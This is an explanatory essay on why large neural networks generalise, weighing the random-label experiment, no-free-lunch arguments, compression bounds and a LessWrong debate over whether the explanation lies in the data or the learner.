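# Can the structure of training data explain why large deep learning models generalise?

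## Generalisation and why it is puzzling in large networks

In machine learning, generalisation is good performance on examples outside the training set. Without it, a trained system would be useless because it could handle only examples whose answers were already known. Deep learning, the method behind current image classifiers and language models, uses neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Many of these networks are large enough to store their training examples, including the mistakes, and older learning theory gave no reason to expect them to do well on new examples, yet they do. Researchers have looked for the reason in the design of the networks, the training procedure and the data. If the reason lies in the data, real images and text have a structure that makes them learnable and that arbitrary data would lack.

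*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) starts with a program that decides whether a photograph contains a cat. The training set is m photographs, each labelled "cat" or "no cat". Theorists treat these labelled photographs as independent draws from a data distribution, an idealised source that produces some photographs often, others rarely, and most arrangements of pixels almost never. The program is a neural network, a function from pixels to labels with p parameters, or weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the correct labels. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

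Suppose a trained network gets 10 of its 1,000 training photographs wrong. Its training error is 1%. Its test error is its error rate on new photographs drawn from the same distribution. Nobody can try every possible photograph, so researchers estimate the test error on a test set that was not used in training. If the network gets 80 of 1,000 such photographs wrong, the estimate is 8% and the generalisation gap, test error minus training error, is 7 percentage points. A small gap does not by itself mean that a model is accurate, since a program that flips a coin has a gap of about zero and is wrong half the time.

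Test error is easy to measure. With 10,000 held-out photographs, a standard probability inequality bounds the true error at about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. However, Nagarajan points out that this does not explain why the network generalises, since it amounts to saying that the network does well on unseen photographs because it did well on other unseen photographs.

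The physicist Zdeborová, in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*, divides what goes into a trained network into architecture, algorithm and data. The architecture is the number, width, type and arrangement of the layers that the input passes through. The algorithm sets the weights, nearly always by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Zdeborová argues that a theory needs all three ingredients. Networks with many layers plainly work better than shallow ones. Good weights must exist, and an efficient procedure must be able to find them. For worst-case data, training even simple networks is computationally prohibitive, so some property of real data must make training tractable. The ingredients also depend on one another, because engineers choose architectures that suit their data. *There Will Be a Scientific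 Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different division into architecture, data, task and learning rule, where the task is the objective that training minimises. The dispute about data requires only a simpler division between the data and the learner, which consists of the architecture, the algorithm and their settings.

### Capacity and the classical bound

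A model's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, including functions that fit noise. The classical worry about high capacity is that it can make a perfect score on the training data worthless as evidence of generalisation. Suppose a rule labels all 1,000 training photographs correctly. If the rule came from a short list written in advance, the score is good evidence that it will work on new photographs, because a bad rule would be unlikely to get all 1,000 right by luck. But if the rule came from a class of functions that contains a match for every possible labelling of those photographs, a perfect score was certain, so it is no evidence of how the rule will do on the next photograph.

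The mathematics follows the same path. For a single function fixed in advance, the error on m random examples strays from the true error by something like 1/√m. Training, however, picks its function after seeing the examples, so a guarantee has to cover the unluckiest function in the class. With N candidate functions, the allowance grows to roughly √(ln N / 2m). A network with p weights of b bits each can represent at most 2^(bp) functions, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to p. This leads to the form that Nagarajan gives for a standard bound, which holds with high probability over the draw of the training set:

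test error ≤ training error + C · √(p/m)

Here C is a constant. If C is 1, then with 100 parameters and 50,000 examples the last term is about 0.045, so the test error is at most 4.5 percentage points higher than the training error. With 1.65 million parameters and the same number of examples, the term is about 5.7, or 570 percentage points, but no error rate can exceed 100%. Once p reaches m, the inequality is vacuous because it holds for every network, including one that guesses. An upper limit that high is compatible with any outcome, so it neither predicts that a large network will fail nor explains why one succeeds.

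Theorists have better measures of capacity than a count of weights. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points to which a class of functions can attach every possible two-way labelling. Rademacher complexity comes from giving the training inputs random labels of +1 and −1, finding the function in the class that agrees with them best, and averaging that agreement over many random labellings. Its value is near 1 for a class that can fit anything. Both measures, as Wilson (2025) observes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, penalise the size of the whole class, including all the functions that training would never select. (Some bounds that weight functions unequally do give real information about large networks.)

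The practical advice from this theory was to keep the model small, penalise large weights, or stop training before the fit became perfect. As Nagarajan recounts, deep learning went against all of this advice, and larger models often generalised better. Zdeborová quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who was already asking in 1995 why heavily parameterised neural networks do not overfit, that is, fit accidental patterns in the training set and so perform worse on new examples.

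### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the puzzle famous with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used two standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in 10 classes, and ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same architecture, optimiser and settings. The random labels were fixed before training, so each image kept the same label on every pass.

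The networks for CIFAR-10 had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, at least 24 for every training image. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. A multilayer perceptron has no such filters and connects every pixel to every unit of its first hidden layer. These are the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues obtained with explicit regularisers, the usual devices against overfitting, switched off:

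| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
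| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The networks learned the training labels almost perfectly but, because those labels were meaningless, necessarily did no better than chance on the test images.

In further runs on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of each image in a different random order, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still reached zero training error. They even began to fit sooner than with random labels on real photographs, perhaps because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object. The paper's tables include no test accuracy for these runs. With pure noise as input, only chance performance is possible, because no rule connects image to label.

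The networks also memorised random labels without any retuning, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. When the team corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, including the wrong labels, and the test error rose steadily with that fraction until the error reached 90%. At intermediate levels of corruption, the networks could therefore fit many wrong labels and still use the remaining signal. This is usually called benign overfitting.

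Regularisers help large networks generalise, but they seem unlikely to be the main reason these networks do so. On ImageNet, Inception V3 scored 77.84% on the test images when trained with data augmentation (adding cropped and otherwise altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (silencing random units during training). Without these regularisers it scored 59.80%, which is still about six hundred times chance. With dropout and weight decay on, the same network also fitted 91.18% of the random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

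Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with a single hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can memorise any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. The construction projects every example onto a line, so that each becomes a single number, and places the threshold of one hidden unit just below each of them. A unit responds only to examples above its threshold, so one can set the output weights in order along the line, each correcting the output for the next example without changing it for the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network has sixteen times as many.

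Capacity alone cannot explain why these networks generalise. In the experiment, small Inception had a generalisation gap of about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random ones, although its capacity was the same in both runs. The standard measures of capacity do not help, because a class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity near its maximum, which makes the bound built on it trivial. Uniform stability, which measures how much the output of a training algorithm can shift when one example changes, cannot explain the difference either. It is a property of the algorithm whatever the labels are, so it has the same value for both runs.

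Only the data changed between the conditions; Zhang and colleagues describe the randomisation as "solely a data transformation". In the random-label runs, the photographs stayed the same and only their relation to the labels was missing. Any explanation of why generalisation was possible in one case and impossible in the other therefore has to involve that relation.

The experiment does not identify which feature of the relation matters, because it destroys the whole relation at once. It also does not show that the learner is irrelevant. In the same table, all four networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set with true labels perfectly, yet small Inception classified 85.75% of the test images correctly and the perceptron with one hidden layer 50.51%. That is a difference of 35 points between learners trained on the same data.

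Many functions fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of these functions over others. It can be a hard restriction, like the shared filters of a convolutional network, or a soft preference. Wilson's example of a soft preference is a polynomial of very high order with a penalty on each term that grows with the term's order. The fitted polynomial is a straight line when a straight line fits the data, and otherwise curves only as much as needed to fit the data.

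Wilson thinks the surprise over random labels was overdone. A Gaussian process, a statistical model much older than deep learning, also fits CIFAR-10 perfectly when some of the labels are random, and it still generalises reasonably, though steadily worse as the share of random labels rises. This seems right, and it means the puzzle applies to flexible learners in general. But the contrast between real and random labels remains, because a preference for simple functions helps only when a simple function is close to the truth, and none is when the labels are random.

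### What "new data" means for a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent of the random-label test on such models. They trained small transformers, the architecture of current language models, on sequences of uniformly random tokens, which can only be memorised. The amount of stored information rose with dataset size and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, about 0.8 bits, for small transformers trained on random labels, so the constant depends on the set-up. In both cases, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

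These figures change the puzzle because they suggest that some large models are too small to memorise their training sets. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, around 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, if the figure holds at that size, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that text. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) had already placed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, firmly among the models with too few parameters to fit their data.

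When a language model trains on each text only once, the generalisation gap is nearly zero by construction, because the loss on each new batch, measured just before the weights change, is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. This would be true even of a bad model, so we still need to explain why the test loss falls so low when the training sample is tiny compared with the number of possible texts.

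Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the same question underlies the older setting. Researchers usually write test error as training error plus the gap between the two, but when training error is zero, the gap is just the test error, so the decomposition explains nothing. They proposed instead to compare two runs of the same learner, one that reuses a limited sample and one that sees fresh examples at every step. In one experiment, the first run made 100 passes over 50,000 synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and the second made one pass over 5 million. Test performance was close, and for 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures the two runs were often within 3 points of each other. If this holds widely, asking why a network generalises from limited data is largely the same as asking why it learns quickly from unlimited data. Their evidence is from image classification, so applying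 this to text is only a reasonable guess.

A language model's loss falls regularly, roughly as a power law, as data, parameters or computation grow. This pattern is called a scaling law. For data, it has the form L = E + B · D^(−β), where L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, E is a floor that more data will not lower, and the scaling exponent β determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Simon and colleagues judge that no framework can yet reliably predict the observed exponents across realistic settings, though researchers have tried to derive them from the statistics of text.

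The assumption that a model sees each training token only once is becoming less accurate, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes with around 20 training tokens per parameter or fewer, and after about ten passes with 300. Heavy repetition can also make a model worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same data ended with a higher loss on held-out text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens fell with the first repetitions and then rose. Overfitting is therefore a problem again for models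 that are large relative to their supply of text.

Repetition also makes it harder to say which data are new. In principle, new data for a language model are passages from the same source that were not in the training text. But the web is full of quotations, licences and mirrored articles, so a held-out page may also be in the training set under another address. Chai and Xiong removed every stretch of training text that exactly matched a stretch of test text before they measured the loss. An exact-match filter leaves paraphrases in place, so some apparent generalisation on web text may be recall of something very similar.

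All of this concerns new samples from the distribution that supplied the training set. Off-distribution generalisation concerns how a model behaves on kinds of input that the training data did not sample, such as a charcoal drawing given to a cat detector trained on photographs, or Finnish text given to a model trained on English. The classical bound does not apply to such cases, even when it is tight, because its derivation assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Zdeborová likewise describes the task as learning the function only on inputs of the same type as those in the training set. For a model trained on much of the web, it is hard to say which inputs are of that type. A user's request is not a random draw from web pages, although it may resemble many of them, so a low average loss on held-out pages does not guarantee good performance on an unusual request.

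## The argument that the explanation must lie in the data

In April 2026, a discussion on the forum LessWrong produced a short argument for seeking the explanation in the data. The discussion began with *Quick Paper Review*, a post by the user LawrenceC about a paper in which Simon and colleagues predict a scientific theory of deep learning. They call this theory learning mechanics and want it to describe training through coarse averages, much as statistical mechanics describes a gas. LawrenceC thought the paper made a good case that some such theory would exist, but a weaker case that it would be broad or useful. LawrenceC also complained that the field had so far mostly derived facts that experimenters already knew.

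A commenter drew a different lesson from the same record, arguing that theory of the learner had become impressive enough for its failure to apply to the largest language models to be informative. A crude theory could fail whether the important complexity lay in the learning process or in the data. Because the theory is sophisticated, the commenter reasoned, its failure suggests that the complexity lies in the data rather than in the learning process, where theorists have been looking.

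The commenter compared this to neuroscience, where a good account of the single neuron helps show how much of a brain's complexity lies inside cells and how much in their organisation. On this view, most successes of learner theory resemble that account of the single neuron. One example is the condition that signals must neither die out nor explode as they pass through the layers. Every working network must meet this condition, whatever it has learned, so the condition does little to explain why a language model can write a program.

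LawrenceC restated the reasoning as an argument by elimination:

1. The success of large deep learning models has an adequate explanation.
2. The explanation lies either in the learner or in the data.
3. Sophisticated theory of the learner has failed to supply it.
4. So the field needs a theory of data.

### Testing the premises

LawrenceC first asked why anyone should think an adequate explanation exists. One exists in the sense that training is a computation that anyone with the code and the data can rerun, and this computation determines the test error. But a log of every weight update would not explain why the models generalise. The argument requires an account short enough to understand and general enough to cover other networks, and the models' success does not guarantee that one exists. Image classifiers and language models may work for a long list of unrelated reasons. The commenter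 did not defend the premise that such an account exists in the exchange. The random-label experiment gives the premise some support, because several architectures showed the same contrast between real and random labels. The contrast therefore probably has a common cause, though that cause could still be too complicated to state.

The choice between learner and data is a weaker point, because elimination works when the alternatives exclude each other, and these do not. In the random-label experiment, test accuracy depended on both the network and the labels, so the explanation could lie in the fit between a learner and its data. If so, the failure of theories that consider only the learner would be unsurprising, and would give no reason to expect theories that consider only the data to succeed. LawrenceC pointed out that the experiment had already ruled out a theory of the learner alone in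 2016.

The failure of learner theory is stronger evidence that the explanation lies in the data if the theory was likely to find an explanation in the learner had there been one. Suppose someone starts out undecided, at 50%, between the learner and the data. A strong theory might fail 50% of the time if the explanation lay in the learner, and 95% of the time if it lay in the data. After the failure, the probability that the explanation lies in the data is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. If a weak theory would fail 90% of the time even when the explanation lay in the learner, the same calculation gives 51%, so its failure is hardly evidence at all. The numbers are invented, but they show why the commenter had to insist that the theory was good.

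LawrenceC disputed this point. Deep learning theory already had sophisticated machinery in 2016, and people gave up on it over the next two years for reasons that had nothing to do with a lack of sophistication. LawrenceC therefore saw no reason to give more weight to the failure of more elaborate mathematics in 2026. Much simpler work had also achieved more. LawrenceC's example was a family of toy models of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. These models led to sparse autoencoders, which separate the features again, and at least one leading AI company uses variants of them in production. LawrenceC added that if learner theory had ruled out the learner, the people who showed this would deserve credit, but it had not failed "to nearly that extent".

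The two positions are closer than they look. LawrenceC had a lower opinion of the theory than the commenter did, and so concluded less from its failure. LawrenceC also asked why a theory of data would be useful in practice if a theory of the learner had not been. That is a fair question about where to put research effort, though a theory can explain something without being useful to engineers.

A few days later LawrenceC published a partial retraction about theories of very wide networks, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. In the best-known version, the neural tangent kernel, each weight moves by only about 1/√N during training, where N is the width. As N grows, the network's internal features stop changing, and training becomes a kind of linear regression on features fixed at the start. Real networks do not learn this way, and small ones have outperformed their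 tangent kernels. Mean-field theory scales the output by 1/N instead of the tangent kernel's 1/√N. The weights can then move by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the features do change.

Greg Yang's Tensor Programs brought both limits into one framework for deep networks and produced a rule called μP, which sets how the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the initial weights should change with width. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which the best learning rate for transformers fell as the networks got wider under the usual settings, but stayed nearly constant under μP. Engineers can therefore tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one.

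This work built on earlier research at Google Brain into how signals travel through random networks, although LawrenceC had at first credited it to one person's brilliance. That research tradition had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that experiments confirmed. This weakens the claim that learner theory has failed, but only for training. A rule for choosing the learning rate does not explain why a trained network does well on new photographs. LawrenceC still considered it far from established that theory would explain this, which features a network learns, or why some architectures work better than others.

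### The no-free-lunch theorem

The commenter also argued more directly from a theorem that Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. Suppose there are m possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and a learner sees fewer than m of them. Its average error on the unseen inputs, taken over every possible way of labelling the inputs with equal weight on each, is exactly 1/2 for every learner.

The smallest interesting case has four inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of the first three and guesses the label of 11. If all three labels are 0, two labellings fit them, one that also labels 11 as 0 and one that labels it as 1. Whatever the learner guesses, it is right for one labelling and wrong for the other. The same is true for each of the eight possible sets of three labels, so every learner is right for 8 of the 16 labellings.

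Now add some structure. Suppose the label is always 0, always 1, a copy of one of the two digits, or the reverse of one of them. Only six labellings remain, and the learners no longer score the same:

| Learner | Guess for the label of 11 | Correct, all 16 labellings | Correct, 6 structured labellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule finder | Applies whichever of the six rules fits the three labels; 0 if none fits | 8 | 6 |
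| Majority | The more common of the three labels | 8 | 2 |
| Minority | The opposite of the majority | 8 | 4 |
| Constant | Always 0 | 8 | 3 |

No learner can beat a coin flip on average when the data has no structure. When the data is structured, the rule finder is always right, but the majority learner does worse than a coin flip, because whenever the label depends on a digit, the fourth label is the one that appeared only once among the first three. Structure in the data is therefore necessary but not sufficient for success across a range of problems.

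LawrenceC argued the second half of this point, that by the same theorem generalisation has to reflect the inductive bias of the model and its training procedure, because a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data except trivially. The constant learner in the table is like the rock, since it scores one half with or without the structure, however many examples it sees.

The theorem doesn't show that structure is necessary for success on a single problem, because it concerns an average over problems, and any learner can be lucky on one. The constant learner, for example, is right whenever the fourth label is 0. The theorem is relevant to deep learning because much the same networks, trained in much the same way, do well on photographs, speech, text and protein sequences. Simon and colleagues argue that this method must therefore rely on features that these kinds of data have in common.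 That seems right, though the theorem doesn't identify those features.

The commenter applied the theorem to language models, which developers first train on a huge body of text and then fine-tune, or train further on a narrower task. If a model generalises from one to the other, the text and the task must share some structure. The commenter admitted that theorists cannot yet say much about this structure. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet engine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the three loss functions alone. One could suppose that fine-tuning adjusts a sparse, hierarchical model of the world that all the tasks share. The commenter thought this claim substantive but hard to refute. It is also a claim about how fine-tuning works on neural networks, as LawrenceC replied, so the commenter's own example of a theory of data is partly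 a theory of the learner.

### How much the theorem proves

Wolpert drew a much stronger conclusion from the theorem: that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This would mean that choosing the model that does best on held-out data is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). They argue that weighting all labellings equally assumes from the start that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, the next label remains a fifty-fifty guess however many examples a learner has seen, so all learners do equally badly.

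Wolpert argued in his defence that anyone who trusts an algorithm must first show that it suits the real world. Several critics accepted this demand and replied that our world plainly has strong regularities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this reply concedes too much. They argue that Wolpert must justify weighting all possible learning problems equally, since that is his assumption, and that it is unclear what a probability distribution over those problems would describe.

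They keep a weaker statement that does not rely on an average. For every algorithm that goes straight from data to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, if the sample covers at most half the possible inputs, then for every learner there is a task on which its expected error is at least a quarter while another learner makes no errors. This counts against explanations that credit the data alone, because the tasks are learnable and the failure comes from a mismatch between the learner and the task.

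Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms take a second input besides the data, a set of candidate rules that the user chooses to suit the problem. For any set of a suitable kind, learning theory can guarantee that such an algorithm will come close to the best rule in the set, but not that the set contains a good rule. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) therefore describes the justification as relative to the model, meaning the set of candidate rules, and holds that no model has an absolute justification. The user can apply the algorithm without first proving that the world is friendly to induction.

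This is a better reply to a sceptic about machine learning than an explanation of why large networks generalise. To explain why a network works on photographs, we still need to know why the candidates included a good rule and why training picked it. A large network can fit any labelling of its training set, so a useful guarantee for it has to treat the candidates unequally.

### Informative bounds for large networks

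Wilson argues that guarantees of this kind have existed for decades and that understanding deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation. The simplest is the countable hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, one gives every function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

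where n is the number of training examples. The proof takes only a few steps. For one fixed function, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Allow each function a share P(h)·δ of the total risk of being wrong, set the two expressions equal and solve for ε. The shares add up to at most δ, so the inequality holds for all the functions at once. A function with a large weight gets a tight guarantee and one with a tiny weight gets a loose one. The number of functions does not appear.

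A natural choice of P gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. If a program can store the trained network in C bits, ln 1/P(h) is at most about C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. One can train the network by any method, compress it and put the file size into the formula. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a file of 1,000 bytes gives a generalisation gap of at most 24 percentage points. The number of weights affects this bound only by changing the size of the compressed file.

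The formula also gives different results for real and random labels. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes can almost never be compressed below about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, so neither can a network that has memorised it. The bound on the gap is then at least 107 percentage points, which is vacuous, as it should be. Wilson notes that bounds of this type can therefore distinguish the two cases, which the standard measures of capacity could not. Dziugaite and Roy obtained an informative bound with the true labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a vacuous one with noisy labels.

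Dziugaite and Roy used a PAC-Bayes bound, a refinement whose guarantee applies to a distribution over functions and weakens the further that distribution moves from the one chosen before training. Lotfi and colleagues used related methods to show that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 90%. Wilson and LawrenceC disagree outright about PAC-Bayes. LawrenceC's second post still counts the random-label result as damning both for older PAC-Bayes approaches and for those that bound a whole class of functions at once. That is fair for the class-wide bounds, but Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST result is a counterexample to the claim about PAC-Bayes in general.

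Bounds for language models took extra work, because the loss on a token has no upper limit and the tokens in a text are not independent. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds for these models too, including some with billions of parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models that make the best use of a given amount of computation. Its inequality allows each token to depend on those before it and accounts for how much the loss varies. The bound on the generalisation gap has three components: the number of parameters per training token, the variance of the loss, and the error from storing the weights at a fixed precision. As these models grow, the first stays constant and the other two shrink, so larger models have better guarantees.

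These bounds limit the gap between training and test loss, which is close to zero anyway when a model is trained on each text only once. They take the training loss as given, so they don't explain why it gets so low.

Wilson thinks that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple functions, and reports that they can take less memory after training than smaller ones. The proposed explanation for why trained networks compress so well is that flat solutions take up a growing share of the weight space as parameters are added, so training is more likely to find one. A solution is flat if its weights can change a good deal without much effect on the loss. Flat solutions are easier to compress because their weights need less precision. Wilson still calls the source of the stronger bias an open question.

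The same idea accounts for double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. The error peaks around the size at which the network can just fit the training set. Beyond that size, many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and the flatter ones become easier to find. Double descent is not unique to deep networks, since Wilson reproduces the curve with a linear model and traces the phenomenon to work from 1989.

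Some experiments suggest that the details of the training algorithm matter less than expected. Wilson cites Geiping and colleagues, who trained large networks on the whole dataset at every step, without the usual random batches, and got nearly the same performance. Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found a network with a low loss, and even this gave competitive generalisation. If the volume account is right, much of the inductive bias comes from the architecture, which determines how much of the weight space each function occupies. That is a real contribution from theory of the learner, and it makes it hard to maintain that such theory has failed completely.

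Still, a preference for some functions helps only if they are the right ones. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a reader suggested that singular learning theory had already solved the problem. That theory studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same function, so simpler functions can occupy more of the weight space. Others replied that it describes an idealised Bayesian learner, not gradient descent. One added that it shows that networks strongly favour some solutions, but not why those solutions are good. Explaining that requires a fact about the data. Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues, who found that both neural networks and real-world data lean towards low complexity. So the case that deep learning is not mysterious already relies on a claim about data.

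More recent work ties the guarantee to what happens inside a particular trained network. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, study fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the gap by

√( (1/n) · Σ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) · rₗ₋₁ )

The sum runs over the layers. Here dₗ is the width of layer l, and rₗ₋₁ is the effective dimension of the features that enter it, roughly the number of directions in which those features vary appreciably across the training examples. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but if its input features vary in only 10 directions, it adds 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 to the sum. With 50,000 examples, the square root for this layer alone is about 0.6. Counting weights instead would give about 4.5.

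In Li and Xu's experiments, larger networks often had features of lower effective dimension, and the bound fell as the networks grew. In a residual network (a convolutional network with connections that skip layers) trained on CIFAR-10, most layers compressed to an effective dimension near zero. However, the version of the theorem that holds without further conditions includes a quantity that depends on the unknown data distribution. To compute the bound from the training data alone, one must assume that the features of the sample and of the whole distribution occupy matching directions, at a certain resolution. Li and Xu leave open the problem of showing when this assumption holds.

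The effective dimension depends on the weights and the inputs, just as the size of the compressed file depends on the network and the labels it had to fit. Both are measured after training. They can be used to certify that the network will generalise, but not to predict, from a description of the photographs, that training will find a compressible network or how many photographs it will need. Learner theory has therefore had more success than the argument by elimination allows, and a theory of data could help make the missing predictions.

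Simon and colleagues anticipated the claim that the field needs a theory of data and not of deep learning. They answer that it needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a model with adjustable parameters learns that structure, and they count both as parts of learning mechanics. LawrenceC agreed in a review that the two are likely to be complementary. They would also be hard to separate. Models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics of the data, and Simon and colleagues leave open which statistics these are and whether they differ between models or between stages of training. If they do differ, nobody could identify the relevant structure by studying the data alone.

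## What it means to credit the data and not the learner

Crediting the data for generalisation could mean several things. The weakest claim is that structure in the data is necessary: without it, no learner beats chance. The random-label experiment supports this, as does the no-free-lunch theorem when averaged over problems, and hardly anyone disputes it. But a necessary condition can explain very little, just as oxygen is necessary for every house fire but doesn't explain why one house burned and the house next door did not.

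A stronger claim is that differences in the data account for most of the differences in how well networks generalise. If so, changing a language model's training text should affect its results more than changing its architecture. This is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the changes being compared.

The strongest claim, that data structure suffices by itself, is false if taken literally, as LawrenceC's example of the rock shows. A more interesting version is that, if the data has the right structure, any learner that reaches a low training error will also do well on new examples. The LessWrong commenter who placed the complexity in the data needs more than the claim that data structure is necessary, because that claim could be true even if all the interesting complexity were in the learner.

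### Why credit cannot always be divided

The philosopher James Woodward has an account of causation that helps to test these claims. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward proposed that X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where the intervention affects Y only by way of X. Shuffling the labels of a training set while keeping the network and its settings the same is an intervention on the data. Replacing the network while keeping the photographs and labels the same is an intervention on the learner. Four of the test accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 show the effect of both:

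| Network | Random labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 10.61% | 50.51% |
| Small Inception | 9.78% | 85.75% |

With true labels, both interventions make a large difference, so data and learner are both causes of the 85.75%. Dividing the credit between them is much harder.

Going from the perceptron with random labels to Inception with true labels raises accuracy by 75.1 points. Restoring the true labels first adds 39.9 points and then replacing the network adds 35.2, so the data get 53% of the credit. Replacing the network first lowers accuracy by 0.8 points and then restoring the true labels adds 76.0, so the data get 101% of the credit. Nothing in the experiment favours one order over the other.

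The share of the credit that goes to the data depends on the starting point. Averaging over the two orders, as game theorists do with the Shapley value, gives the data 77%. If a program that always names the same class replaced the perceptron, it would score 10% with either set of labels, and the average would drop to about 50%. The problem is that the effects are not additive. A better network adds 35 points with true labels and nothing with random ones, and about 36 points of the total gain appear only when both changes are made together. Simon and colleagues see interactions of this sort as the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning. The combined effect of the ingredients of training is hard to work out, even though anyone can inspect them.

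The claim about differences can still be meaningful if it specifies a range of datasets and a range of learners. Comparing five similar transformers on English text, birdsong and white noise will make the data look all-important, whereas comparing a transformer, a perceptron and a lookup table on three similar collections of web pages will make the learner look all-important.

### The redescription objection

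A sceptic might object that crediting the data adds nothing, because any helpful feature of the data can be restated as a fact about the learner. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that networks classify photographs well because images have particular statistical regularities, such as brightness that mostly changes gradually within an object. A referee raised the sceptic's objection to an early version of the paper. Gradient descent tends to select functions of low norm, roughly those with small coefficients, and such functions are fairly smooth. The referee suggested treating this tendency as a restriction on the functions that the network can effectively use. The restriction would then explain the success without any mention of the smoothness of images.

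Batterman and Woodward accept that one can sometimes restate things this way, but they deny that it undermines their view. A network trained on random labels has the same capacity and the same tendency towards low norms as one trained on true labels. It presumably still finds a function with the lowest norm that fits the labels, but any function that fits random labels has a high norm, and the one it finds fails on new images. A function of much lower norm fits the true labels. The outcome therefore depends on the data, wherever one locates the preference for low norms.

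This seems right, because redescribing a network does not change what happens when someone shuffles the labels. But the same reasoning applies to the learner. Statisticians can restate a learner's preference as an assumption about the world, but this does not change what happens when someone removes the preference and leaves the data alone. The reply therefore shows that the data matter, but gives no reason to think they matter more than the learner.

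Batterman and Woodward also point out that some helpful features of data cannot be restated this way. Their example is the share of data points that lie near the decision boundary between classes. Few photographs show an animal that could be either a cat or a dog, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

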